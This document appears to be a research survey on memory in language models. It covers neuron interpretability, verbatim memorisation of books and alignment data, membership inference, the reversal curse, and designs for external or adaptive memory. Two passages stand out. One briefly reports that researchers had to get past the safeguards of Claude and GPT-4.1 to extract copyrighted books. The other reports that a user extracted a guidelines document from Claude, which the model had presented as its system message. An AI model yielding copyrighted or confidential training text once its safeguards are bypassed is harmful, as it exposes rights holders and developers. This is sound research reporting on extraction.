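The 90% figure depends on how strongly a neuron must respond for the response to count, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata's earlier project had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in that model each have one main meaning.

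Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The dispute is partly about words, because a neuron for "things to do with the *Titanic*" might have one meaning or several, depending on whether other voyages and steam engines count as part of that subject.

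Other tests avoid some of this difficulty by measuring what neurons do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model on each run, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote a short description of each neuron they tested and used it to predict whether the neuron would respond strongly to a passage. These predictions were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic.

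Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to the model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron is not one of these cases, even though it serves two unrelated facts, because it adds the same name for both. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a model's internal activity as sparsely with neurons as with the features that sparse autoencoders extract, so they may have less need to separate the activity into new features than they had assumed.

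Even if MLP neurons don't pack concepts together, other parts of the network might. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this packing happens mainly in the residual stream, which needs more compression because it carries many kinds of information at once. Linsefors also argues that packing concepts together everywhere would create too much interference for the network to work well.

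### Why a neuron with one job still pools many episodes

If neurons are as clean as Cammarata suggests, training on one subject may do less damage to unrelated subjects than the older picture implied. But a neuron usually responds to a subject, a word or a pattern that many documents share, so clean neurons don't imply that the network also keeps its training episodes apart.

With plain gradient descent, a neuron's value is a sum of changes, like the weights of a linear layer, and an example that does not activate the neuron adds nothing to it. If a neuron responded only to the *Titanic*, pages about Canberra would not change its value, but every page about the ship that activated it and left some error to correct would. A history book, a film review and a quiz would all contribute to the same sum. Making a neuron more selective would therefore exclude pages about other subjects, but the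 contributions of the remaining pages would still be mixed together. The finished neuron might be easy to interpret, because it clearly promotes the word "iceberg" when the text is about the ship, but its value would not show how many pages contributed to that behavior.

Later training can add to the same sums. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report a case in which fine-tuning reused the functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. This is efficient because the model doesn't have to develop a new detector for a subject it can already detect. A neuron's weights can therefore combine learning from both stages.

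A neuron could hold a record of one document if it responded to nothing else. Cammarata finds that larger models have more specialized neurons, so one neuron for cars in a small model may correspond to many neurons for particular cars in a larger one. But even a neuron for one particular car would respond to every page about that car. Models also have far fewer neurons than training documents. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, while Ruis and colleagues' small sample of training data contained 5 million documents.

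Combinations of neurons are a more promising way to keep documents separate. Melons, five-dollar bags and solved equations each appear on many pages, but very few pages contain all three. The blog post could therefore activate a combination of neurons that almost no other page does, even if each neuron responds to a single feature found on many pages. The hippocampus is thought to separate similar events in a comparable way. Such a combination would let the model recover unusual wording from the right cue, but it would not record which blog the post came from or its date unless the text included them.

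## Training text recovered from released models

Released models can sometimes reproduce long stretches of text from their training data, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that training leaves only facts and skills. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2021, and later studies measured how often it happens. The survey *SoK* (2023) cites an estimate that GPT-J, an open model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. In *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting*, Leybzon (2024) gave a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo the first 32 tokens of each of 1.2 million training documents. The model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly for 2.19% of the documents.

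Such percentages depend on the lengths of the cue and the continuation, and on whether small errors are allowed. They are also averages, which can hide a few works that a model has memorised almost completely.

### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked at individual books instead. They took overlapping 100-token passages from 200 books and calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50:

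p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each term is the probability of one correct token. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

In a novel published after the Llama 3.1 models were trained, no passage reached even 10⁻¹³%, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. A passage that passes the test is therefore very unlikely to have been produced by chance.

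The table shows how much of two books the extracted passages covered at three stricter cutoffs. All three models had trained on Books3, a collection that includes both books.

| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
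| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the 200 books were more like *Sandman Slim*. Across random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate was only about 0.6%. But the same model generated nearly all 304 pages of *Harry Potter* when the researchers supplied only the first few words and the chapter headings. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

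Other books need a longer cue. The extracted passages covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token cues and nearly 80% with 800-token cues.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. By this measure they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, and the researchers had to get past the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised. Most of their experiments on other books in copyright recovered 10% or less.

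Tests that count only exact matches can miss a lot of memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of continuing exactly, but an 86% chance of continuing to within five small edits of the original.

### Text that a model normally does not produce

A model can also memorise text that it doesn't reproduce in ordinary use. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 81 copyrighted books, prompting them with descriptions of scenes instead of the books' own words. It measured the share of each book's words that appeared in matching runs of at least five words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% on average, and no run was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on one author's books, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1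 reproduced an average of 48.5% of other authors' books, with some runs of more than 460 words.

The average overstates how complete the recall was. About three-quarters of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine words, collected over 100 attempts at each scene. Long runs are much better evidence of recall. For example, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

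The fine-tuning data did not include the test books, so the models must have learned them earlier. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which were almost certainly in the pretraining data, had a similar effect, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered little text. In Llama 3.1 405B, the text was easy to recover after pretraining, hard to recover after the model was trained to follow instructions, and mostly recoverable again after further fine-tuning. This is good evidence that a text can remain stored in a model after it becomes hard to recover.

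Courts have differed on whether weights like these contain copies. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics, that both the text a model outputs and the text memorised inside it can be infringing copies. Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal. The same month as the Munich ruling, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store its training data, and found no infringement on that basis. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. Liu and colleagues suggest that the London court might have decided differently if the evidence had shown that the weights retained copies. The two rulings do not directly contradict each other, because the cases involved different laws and different kinds of model.

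### Questions and guidelines from later training

Models can also reproduce data from the later stages of training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sampled a million texts from OLMo 2 and compared them with the model's published fine-tuning data. A letter-by-letter comparison suggested that the model had memorised almost nothing, but the researchers found at least ten times as many matches when they compared the texts' meanings using numerical summaries called embeddings.

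In one match, the model reproduced a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. It kept the right answer, 5184, but changed all four wrong options. The two versions scored 0.70 for similarity of spelling, below the usual cutoff of 0.9, and 0.99 for similarity of meaning. A new question of the same type might also score highly for meaning, but the shared numbers make it unlikely that this question is new.

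Barbero and colleagues also recovered training questions word for word from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with rewards for solving problems. This surprised them because the reward depends on the solution and does not directly train the model to predict the question. Yet some questions became about a million times more probable after this training, and the researchers don't know why.

The best-known recovered document is a set of guidelines describing the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. Richard Weiss, a user, obtained a long version of it from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on that document, including in supervised learning (training on example text). She added that the recovered versions were not always completely accurate, but most were faithful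 to the original.

Weiss first noticed the document as a section of the text the model presented as its system message, the instructions a developer places in the context. The model had reproduced text from its training but attributed it to the wrong source. Askell's confirmation established where the text came from, since the model's answer could not.

### Testing for membership from outside

Membership inference can sometimes detect training text that a model can't recite, but a low loss alone is weak evidence. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 on a blog post about melons and 0.5 on a standard software licence. The lower loss doesn't show that the licence was in the training data, because licences are predictable anyway.

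A better test also uses a reference model that did not train on the text:

score = loss of the tested model ÷ loss of the reference model

If the reference model's losses are 2.5 on the blog post and 0.5 on the licence, the scores are 0.8 and 1.0. The tested model predicts the post unusually well for a text of its kind, so the post is more likely to have been in its training data. To choose a cutoff, the tester also needs scores for similar texts that were definitely not in the data.

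Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) used this score in *Mosaic Memory* on a model with 1.3 billion weights. They wrote 200 artificial passages, inserted 100 of them into books and fine-tuned the model on the books. When a passage had appeared ten times, the score ranked it as more likely to be training data than an unused passage 90% of the time. After a single appearance, this fell to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

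Pretraining text is harder to detect. These passages were in a fine-tuning set of only 8.7 million tokens, whereas pretraining spreads a model's limited capacity over trillions. Training on an average pretraining passage usually changes the model's loss on it only slightly compared with how much loss normally varies between texts. Some tests also appeared to work because the training texts differed from the comparison texts in other ways. For example, if all the training texts are from 2020 and all the others are from 2024, a test may only be detecting their age. Membership inference works best on text that was repeated, unusual or used in fine-tuning.

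The tested model only outputs probabilities. The tester supplies the text, the reference model and the cutoff, and draws the conclusion. Similarly, a forester can find evidence of a drought in a tree's rings without the tree remembering the drought.

### Why some passages survive

Repetition in the training data is the main reason models memorise some texts more than others. Experiments that insert controlled numbers of copies into training data confirm this. Liu and colleagues found that models memorised much more of the books with more Goodreads ratings (rank correlation 0.70). Popular books are widely quoted online. Cooper and colleagues extracted passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from Phi 4, which did not train on whole books in copyright. The passages were famous quotations from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4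 had probably learned elsewhere.

The copies don't have to be identical. When Shilov and colleagues replaced four of the roughly 100 tokens in each repeated copy of a passage, the test's success rate fell only from 90% to 87%. With 32 tokens replaced, it was 68%, still higher than for a passage that appeared once. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, reports the same group's later finding that, in real training data, passages with 1,000 exact copies also had more than 20,000 near-copies. Developers who remove only exact copies can therefore leave most of the repetition in place.

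A model can sometimes reproduce a text without storing much. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) examined passages that Pythia could recite although they seemed to be rare in its training data. About 54% followed a template, and the cue usually supplied the details that vary. For example, a model that knows a standard licence can recite one project's version by copying the project's name from the cue. Another 21% were variants of other texts, 17% continued a pattern such as a numbered list, and 8% combined common patterns. In some cases, Pythia could produce the passage before being trained on it.

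General knowledge of language also helps models memorise other passages. When Huang, Yang and Potts shuffled the tokens of ordinary passages, Pythia usually memorised shorter stretches of them. Better-trained versions of the model memorised longer stretches of both the ordinary and the shuffled passages. Reciting text therefore depends partly on the skills a model uses to write new text.

### Passages apparently seen once

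Repetition cannot explain how a model memorises a passage it encountered only once. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for passages that Pythia-1B and Amber-7B had memorised this way. To exclude simple text, they chose passages that a standard compression program could shrink by no more than 20%. They then gave different checkpoints of each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the actual next 64 tokens.

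The models had not memorised the vast majority of these passages. For the rest, recall went up and down during training but did not steadily fade. For some passages, the model's output was more than 50 edits away from the original at one checkpoint and fewer than 10 at a later one, although the model had apparently not seen the passage again in between.

Duan and colleagues also recovered these passages from the earlier checkpoint by making small random changes to its weights. They tried 200 sets of changes and kept the best result for each passage. The same procedure did not recover passages that the model had never seen or had seen without memorising. The researchers conclude that the recovered passages had been in the weights all along, and call them latent memories.

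Near-copies could explain much of this. Duan and colleagues counted a passage as repeated only if another training text shared at least 30 consecutive tokens with the 64 they tested. Two well-placed changes can split 64 tokens into runs shorter than 30, so this count can miss near-copies. Shilov and colleagues found that four changes to a somewhat longer passage hardly weakened memorisation.

The examples in the paper add to this doubt. One is an automated message telling Spanish speakers in an Ubuntu chat room where to find help, and another is a blog's disclaimer about product claims. Both are the kind of text that appears in many slightly different versions. At two checkpoints, the model's output for the Ubuntu message included a command that was not in the original passage, which suggests that the model had learned from other versions of the message.

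The experiment with random changes doesn't rule this out. Duan and colleagues chose the latent passages because the model could produce them later, which would favour passages with near-copies. They chose the unseen passages differently, so the two groups may have differed in more than whether the model had trained on them.

Huang, Yang and Potts tested single exposures directly, using recent internet text that had little overlap with Pythia's training data. After one exposure in a batch of 128, the 6.9-billion-weight model could at its best reproduce only 12 tokens in a row on average. For shuffled text, the average was five. Pythia's real pretraining used batches of 1,024, so a single passage would have had even less effect.

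This makes it unlikely that models of this size often memorise long passages from one exposure. But the test covered only 16 passages and 200 updates, so it could have missed rare cases or passages that become recoverable much later.

### Is verbatim recall episodic?

Duan and colleagues call the persistent passages "episodic" memories, and there is a reasonable case for the term. A recited passage can preserve arbitrary details that general knowledge would not supply, as the first condition of the four-part test requires. The right cue can bring the passage back, even without using its words. Small errors do not weaken the case, since people also reconstruct parts of what they remember.

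But the recited text usually reproduces what a document says without recording any particular occasion when the model trained on it. Llama 3.1 70B may have trained on many copies and quotations of *Harry Potter*, and the recovered book does not show which of them supplied any given sentence. Similarly, most people who can sing their national anthem could not say which of the hundreds of times they heard it taught them the second line.

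Models also have trouble with the second condition, keeping an encounter apart from similar ones. When Liu and colleagues cued GPT-4o with one scene from a book, about 40% of the matching runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of that book. For *Midnight's Children*, descriptions of 23 different scenes all produced the same passage. The model failed to keep different passages apart, which should be easier than keeping apart two encounters with the same passage.

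The fourth condition is only partly met. A model can use a recited passage in an answer, but it may not be able to distinguish the recited parts from the rest. In one output from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a question about dividing polynomials matched the training data word for word. The working that followed was new, because the training data had only questions and final answers. Barbero and colleagues could tell where the recitation ended because they could compare the output with the training data.

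Source and time are the hardest requirements to meet. A model could have learned from any page about J. K. Rowling that she wrote *Harry Potter*. The best candidate for an episodic memory would be a document that appeared only once in the training data and included its own date and address, such as a chat log. If a model could recite the whole log when asked about its contents, the recitation would preserve one document's details, including where and when the conversation took place. The recitation still would not show when the model had trained on the log, or whether it had trained on it at all.

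## Tests that give a model a separate store of experiences

A model can use a sentence in its context more freely than a fact it learned from the same sentence in training. The best-known example is the reversal curse. A model trained on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" may name Cruise's mother but fail to name Pfeiffer's son. If the sentence is in its context, it can do both. A model might therefore benefit from a separate store that keeps its experiences and returns them to the context when needed.

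### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the description first. The largest model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. The researchers also trained on facts with the name first, then prompted the model with the description. The model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name, so they did not find even the weak trace that O'Neill and colleagues detected for forgotten facts.

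GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4 had trained on, and its developers may have fine-tuned it to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without that kind of fine-tuning showed the same pattern.

The reversal curse probably arises because models learn to predict text from left to right. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this training never requires the model to predict A from B.

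Researchers later found several ways around the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact in the reversed copies, which greatly improved performance on reversals. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, without using reversed text. These sentences don't state who is married to whom, but they raised the success rate of a model with 1 billion weights from near zero to 50%.

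Another remedy is to hide some words in the training text and have the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models given ordinary next-word training still scored near 0% on reversals. On facts about invented celebrities, two versions of the hidden-word method scored 86.4% and 45.0%, though with different models. Both scores fell to zero when training never hid the name the test asked for.

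Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for each fact and its reverse. The two patterns were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. The models seemed to have stored two separate entries instead of one fact they could read in either direction, although the probe might have missed a more complicated link.

The reversal curse is therefore not a fixed limit of language models. But developers have to apply these remedies during training, before they know what users will ask, and a document can be used to answer many questions besides those that reverse its statements.

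### Learning something before it is useful

In experiments dating back to 1929, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored mazes containing food and water. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the one they needed. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned something they had no use for at the time. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that models trained by gradient descent mostly lack this ability, and that the reversal curse is one example.

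Suppose a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Who did Plato teach?" from its weights. It can also answer "Who taught Aristotle?" when the sentence is in its context. The model has learned the fact and can reverse facts like it, but it may still fail to answer the second question without the sentence in its context.

To test this, the researchers trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each one had encountered. They used four sets of tasks:

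| Task | What training included | What the latent test required |
|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | Definitions of 4,096 codes, and messages encoded with them | Encoding symbols that were in a code's definition but not in its practice messages |
| Simple reversals | 20,000 relations among 1,000 invented things, and 19,800 of their reverses | The other 200 reverses |
| Semantic structure | 11,000 documents about a hierarchy of invented categories | Reversals and other inferences from the documents |
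| Mazes | Routes to 15 objects in each maze | Finding five other objects that the routes had passed |

On the codebooks, an ordinary model could recite a code's full definition from memory. It could also encode the held-back symbols if the definition was in its context, but without the definition there, it scored close to zero. The result for reversals was similar.

Lampinen and colleagues then added an oracle, a retrieval procedure set up to always supply something relevant. During both training and testing, it placed three to seven training documents in the context, including at least one relevant document and usually some irrelevant ones. With the oracle, models did very well on the latent tests for codebooks and reversals. Larger training batches did not produce the same improvement, and neither did retrieving only irrelevant documents, so the benefit came from the content of the retrieved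 documents.

The oracle helped less with the other tasks. In the semantic structure task, an ordinary model could often guess from similar cases, for example that eagles had wings because most birds in the documents did. When the researchers made such guesses harder, both models did worse and the advantage of retrieval became clearer but stayed modest. Retrieval also helped in the mazes, though the models still often failed to reach the held-back objects.

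A model also has to learn how to use what it retrieves. In the reversals task, one in eight training sequences put a relation and its reverse side by side, which gave the model practice in using one part of a text to predict another. Without these sequences, a model with the oracle scored about 12% on the latent test. On the codebooks, it scored about 6% without the equivalent practice. Large language models probably get plenty of this practice from ordinary documents, which often state something and then refer back to it.

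Models sometimes combine information from separate training documents, as Treutlein and colleagues' models did when they identified hidden cities from distances. But those models had thousands of examples relevant to each city, while Lampinen and colleagues' claim is about specific details that training never required a model to use in a new way. Lampinen and colleagues accept that the boundary between the two kinds of case is unclear.

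In complementary learning systems theory, the usual reason for having a fast store is that it protects against interference. These experiments suggest that it also keeps details that had no use when an episode was recorded, so the model can work out what follows from them later.

### Finding the right episode

An oracle shows what a model could do if it always retrieved the right document, but doesn't show whether a real system could find that document. Lampinen and colleagues say they deliberately avoided this problem. In one version of the mazes, they had to limit retrieval to routes from the same maze that included the target object and started at or near the model's position. A real system would have to work out that these features mattered.

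Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, tested retrieval on 16,309 facts from Wikipedia. Their software stored each fact under a key made from its subject and the type of information, such as "France" and "capital". Looking up the exact key found the right fact every time. Searching by similarity of meaning, as many retrieval systems do, found it 45.7% of the time, and only 4.1% of the time when the store held ordinary sentences instead of structured facts.

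Exact lookup still needs something to turn a user's question into the right key. This is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but much harder for "Have I ever had a problem like this before?". Similarity search looks for the best few matches, but some questions need every relevant episode. A system that retrieved three failed repairs and missed twenty successful ones would give bad advice about whether the repair usually works.

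### Five requirements for an artificial episodic memory

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose five properties that an episodic memory should have if a language model is to work on long tasks:

- **Long-term storage:** the memory lasts however much text the model processes afterwards.
- **Explicit reasoning:** the model can answer questions about the memory and reason with it.
- **Single-shot learning:** one exposure is enough.
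- **Instance-specific content:** the memory keeps details of one particular event.
- **Contextual relations:** it links the event to when, where and why it happened.

The last two overlap with the first three conditions of the four-part test for a retained training episode, and explicit reasoning corresponds to the fourth. Single-shot learning is an additional requirement, so a model that needed a hundred repetitions to retain a dated event could still pass the four-part test. It would be a poor assistant, though, because most events in a conversation happen once.

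Pink and colleagues rated existing methods against these properties:

| Method | Long-term | Explicit | Single-shot | Instance-specific | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping text in the context, in compressed form | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searching a store of text | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Searching a store of linked facts | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
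| Efficient fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Editing individual facts in the weights | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |

No method has all five, so Pink and colleagues suggest combining methods. An external store would save events from the context and return them when needed, and the model's weights would gradually learn general knowledge from the stored events.

### External stores

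In the simplest design, retrieval software compares the embedding of a question with those of the stored texts and adds the closest matches to the context. The low ratings for context in Pink and colleagues' table reflect how developers usually build these stores. Many save passages with little information about where they came from, but the software could also save a date, a source and the surrounding conversation. If a user mentioned on 3 March that a bag cost five dollars and held three melons, a store that saved the whole exchange and its date could meet all four conditions of the test for that conversation, as long as the search found the right entry. *Learning to Remember* rates support for tracing where information came from and for deleting it as strongest in external stores and weakest in weights.

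Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested models on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of the tasks without any memory and 90% with records of earlier tasks in its context. All the records went into the context, so the model did not have to search for the right one. With a store too large for the context, the model would also face the retrieval problem that Zahn and colleagues measured.

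Stores also need a way to handle corrections. If a user moves from Leeds to York, the old and new addresses may both remain as ordinary text. In tests of leading models, Zahn and colleagues found that the share of answers that gave only the corrected value ranged from 0% to 100%. Deleting the old entry would solve this but also remove the evidence that the user once lived in Leeds. Dating the entries can preserve both facts, but the model must then reliably use the latest one for questions about the present.

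### Memory that changes while the model runs

A different design lets some of the network's own weights keep updating after training. Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old knowledge but cannot form new long-term memories. In a standard model, attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward weights stay fixed after training. Their system, Hope, adds weights that update at several speeds in between. The fast weights soon lose what they learned, while the slow ones keep it longer. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this arrangement can partly restore knowledge that the faster weights have lost.

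Titans, an earlier system on which Hope builds, adds a small memory network that learns by gradient descent as the model reads. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) explains that Titans measures surprise by the gradient of the memory's error and changes the network's weights more for surprising text, as in ordinary training. *Titan-Llama* (2026) adds similar modules to an existing language model. The modules replace attention to distant text and extend the usable context for certain tasks.

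Such a module can learn from a single pass, but it stores everything in shared weights, so interference is again a problem. Zahn and colleagues studied a simple stand-in for these modules that stores each fact by adding the outer product of its value and key to a single weight matrix. Looking up one fact returns a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query, as in the dual form of a linear layer.

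If the keys have length 1, the right value has a weight of 1, and each wrong value has a weight equal to its key's similarity to the right key. With 20 facts whose keys all have a similarity of 0.3 to each other, the 19 wrong values have a total weight of 5.7. Facts about similar subjects have similar keys, so they interfere with each other the most.

In the experiments, recall collapsed after as few as five facts when the facts' average similarity was above 0.6, and after roughly 20 to 75 facts when it was moderate. With 10,000 scientific measurements, whose average similarity was 0.96, the neural memory recalled only 0.02% correctly.

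Zahn and colleagues conclude that no increase in size could overcome this interference, but their evidence does not establish that for Titans or Hope. The stand-in adds every fact at full strength, whatever the memory already returns. Titans uses a more complex network and updates its memory according to the error in what the memory returns, which can correct some of the overlap. Zahn and colleagues cite a reported accuracy of 98.8% for Titans on a recall test, although they say nobody has established how accurately it recalls facts when many are closely related.

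Pink and colleagues note that memories of this kind have limited capacity and eventually lose information from very long texts. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* describes a system that instead writes each item to a separate store, where later updates cannot disturb it. Researchers also disagree about how long memories like Titans keep their contents. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues, 2026) classifies Titans as memory for use within a single run, whereas the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this family of memories as lasting from one run to the next. An assistant whose memory weights reset after each conversation could not recall a conversation from last week.

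### Reserving a few weights for new facts

Developers can also limit interference by changing very few weights for each new fact. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) does this with memory layers, which hold a large table of slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer uses only the few slots whose keys match best, and training on a new fact updates only some of those. Full fine-tuning, by comparison, can change every weight in the model.

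The method avoids slots that the model uses for many kinds of text. It gives each slot a score:

score = share of the new text's lookups × log((N + 1) / (background batches that use the slot + 1))

N is the number of batches of ordinary text the researchers compared against. Suppose N is 200, and two slots each account for 4% of the lookups in the new text. If the model looks up the first slot in only one of those batches, the slot's score is 0.04 × log(201/2), or about 0.18. If it looks up the second in all 200, that slot's score is zero. Training would change the first slot and leave the second unchanged to protect general knowledge.

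In the 2025 work, this gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than full fine-tuning or LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tried it on an existing model with 500 million weights in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They replaced three of its feed-forward layers with memory layers, retrained these until the model worked again, and then taught the model 1,000 trivia questions. Full fine-tuning consistently made the model worse at a separate set of maths problems, while updating selected slots let it learn the trivia quickly with little forgetting. The study was small, and the best way to choose slots differed between two sets of questions.

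Like the reserved units in *Memorization Sinks*, these slots protect earlier learning against later training, but they do not turn it into a record of events. The content of a text determines which slots it uses, so two articles about the same football club would probably change many of the same ones. The slots might store the name of the club's new manager for years without storing the date or which newspaper reported it. Sparse updates therefore make fine-tuning better at long-term storage but leave it weak on the two properties that concern particular events and their context.

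### Memories that get worse as a model rewrites them

In many systems with external stores, the model keeps short lessons instead of full records. It writes a lesson after each task and revises the collection as more tasks arrive. This saves space and seems to resemble how people form general knowledge from events. But in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that repeated rewriting often makes the lessons worse.

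The researchers used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which a solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. They then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to these puzzles, updating the lessons after each solution. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. Both methods used the same solutions, so the solutions did not cause the decline.

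Because the researchers had chosen puzzles GPT-5.4 had already solved, some of the drop could have been bad luck on later attempts. They therefore repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting, and GPT-5.4 failed 13 puzzles in every run, although it had solved each at least once without memory.

A further experiment changed what the model could do when it updated its lessons:

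| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add new lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting caused much of the damage, but errors in old lessons also affected new ones. Even the best method of writing lessons did worse than keeping the records, which suggests that the model lost some useful information the first time it summarised a task.

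The faulty lessons had several causes. The model sometimes combined puzzles that followed different rules. It also dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, so advice about one kind of household task misled it on another that looked similar. When it built its memory from very similar puzzles, the lessons fitted those puzzles too closely and failed on simple variations. Stories changed in a loosely similar way when Bartlett's subjects retold them.

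Stronger models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let four models manage their own memories through a coding agent, and all four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 went from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than its score without memory.

Lessons sometimes work better than records. On AppWorld, a test of operating simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one lesson-writing method and at most 70% with records of past tasks. Zhang and colleagues also accept that a store of records cannot grow forever and that models will eventually need to draw general lessons from it. They recommend drawing those lessons selectively and keeping the evidence.

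Yamanaka and colleagues also recommend storing whole experiences and extracting information only when a task needs it. In their experiment, a model answered questions about company rules and could fetch a document up to 100 times. When it saved only the part that answered the current question, it often had to fetch the same document again and soon reached the limit, whereas saving whole documents let it keep answering for longer. The researchers work for Kioxia, which makes storage devices, but they acknowledge that whole records take up more space and that a model needs much more computation to read long texts each time it answers a question.

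### Stores and past training

An external store records only experiences that occur after developers switch it on. It could return last month's conversation about melons, but not the blog post from pretraining that taught the model to solve 3x + 5 = 20. Memory modules and new slots have the same limit because they learn only from text the model processes after developers add them.

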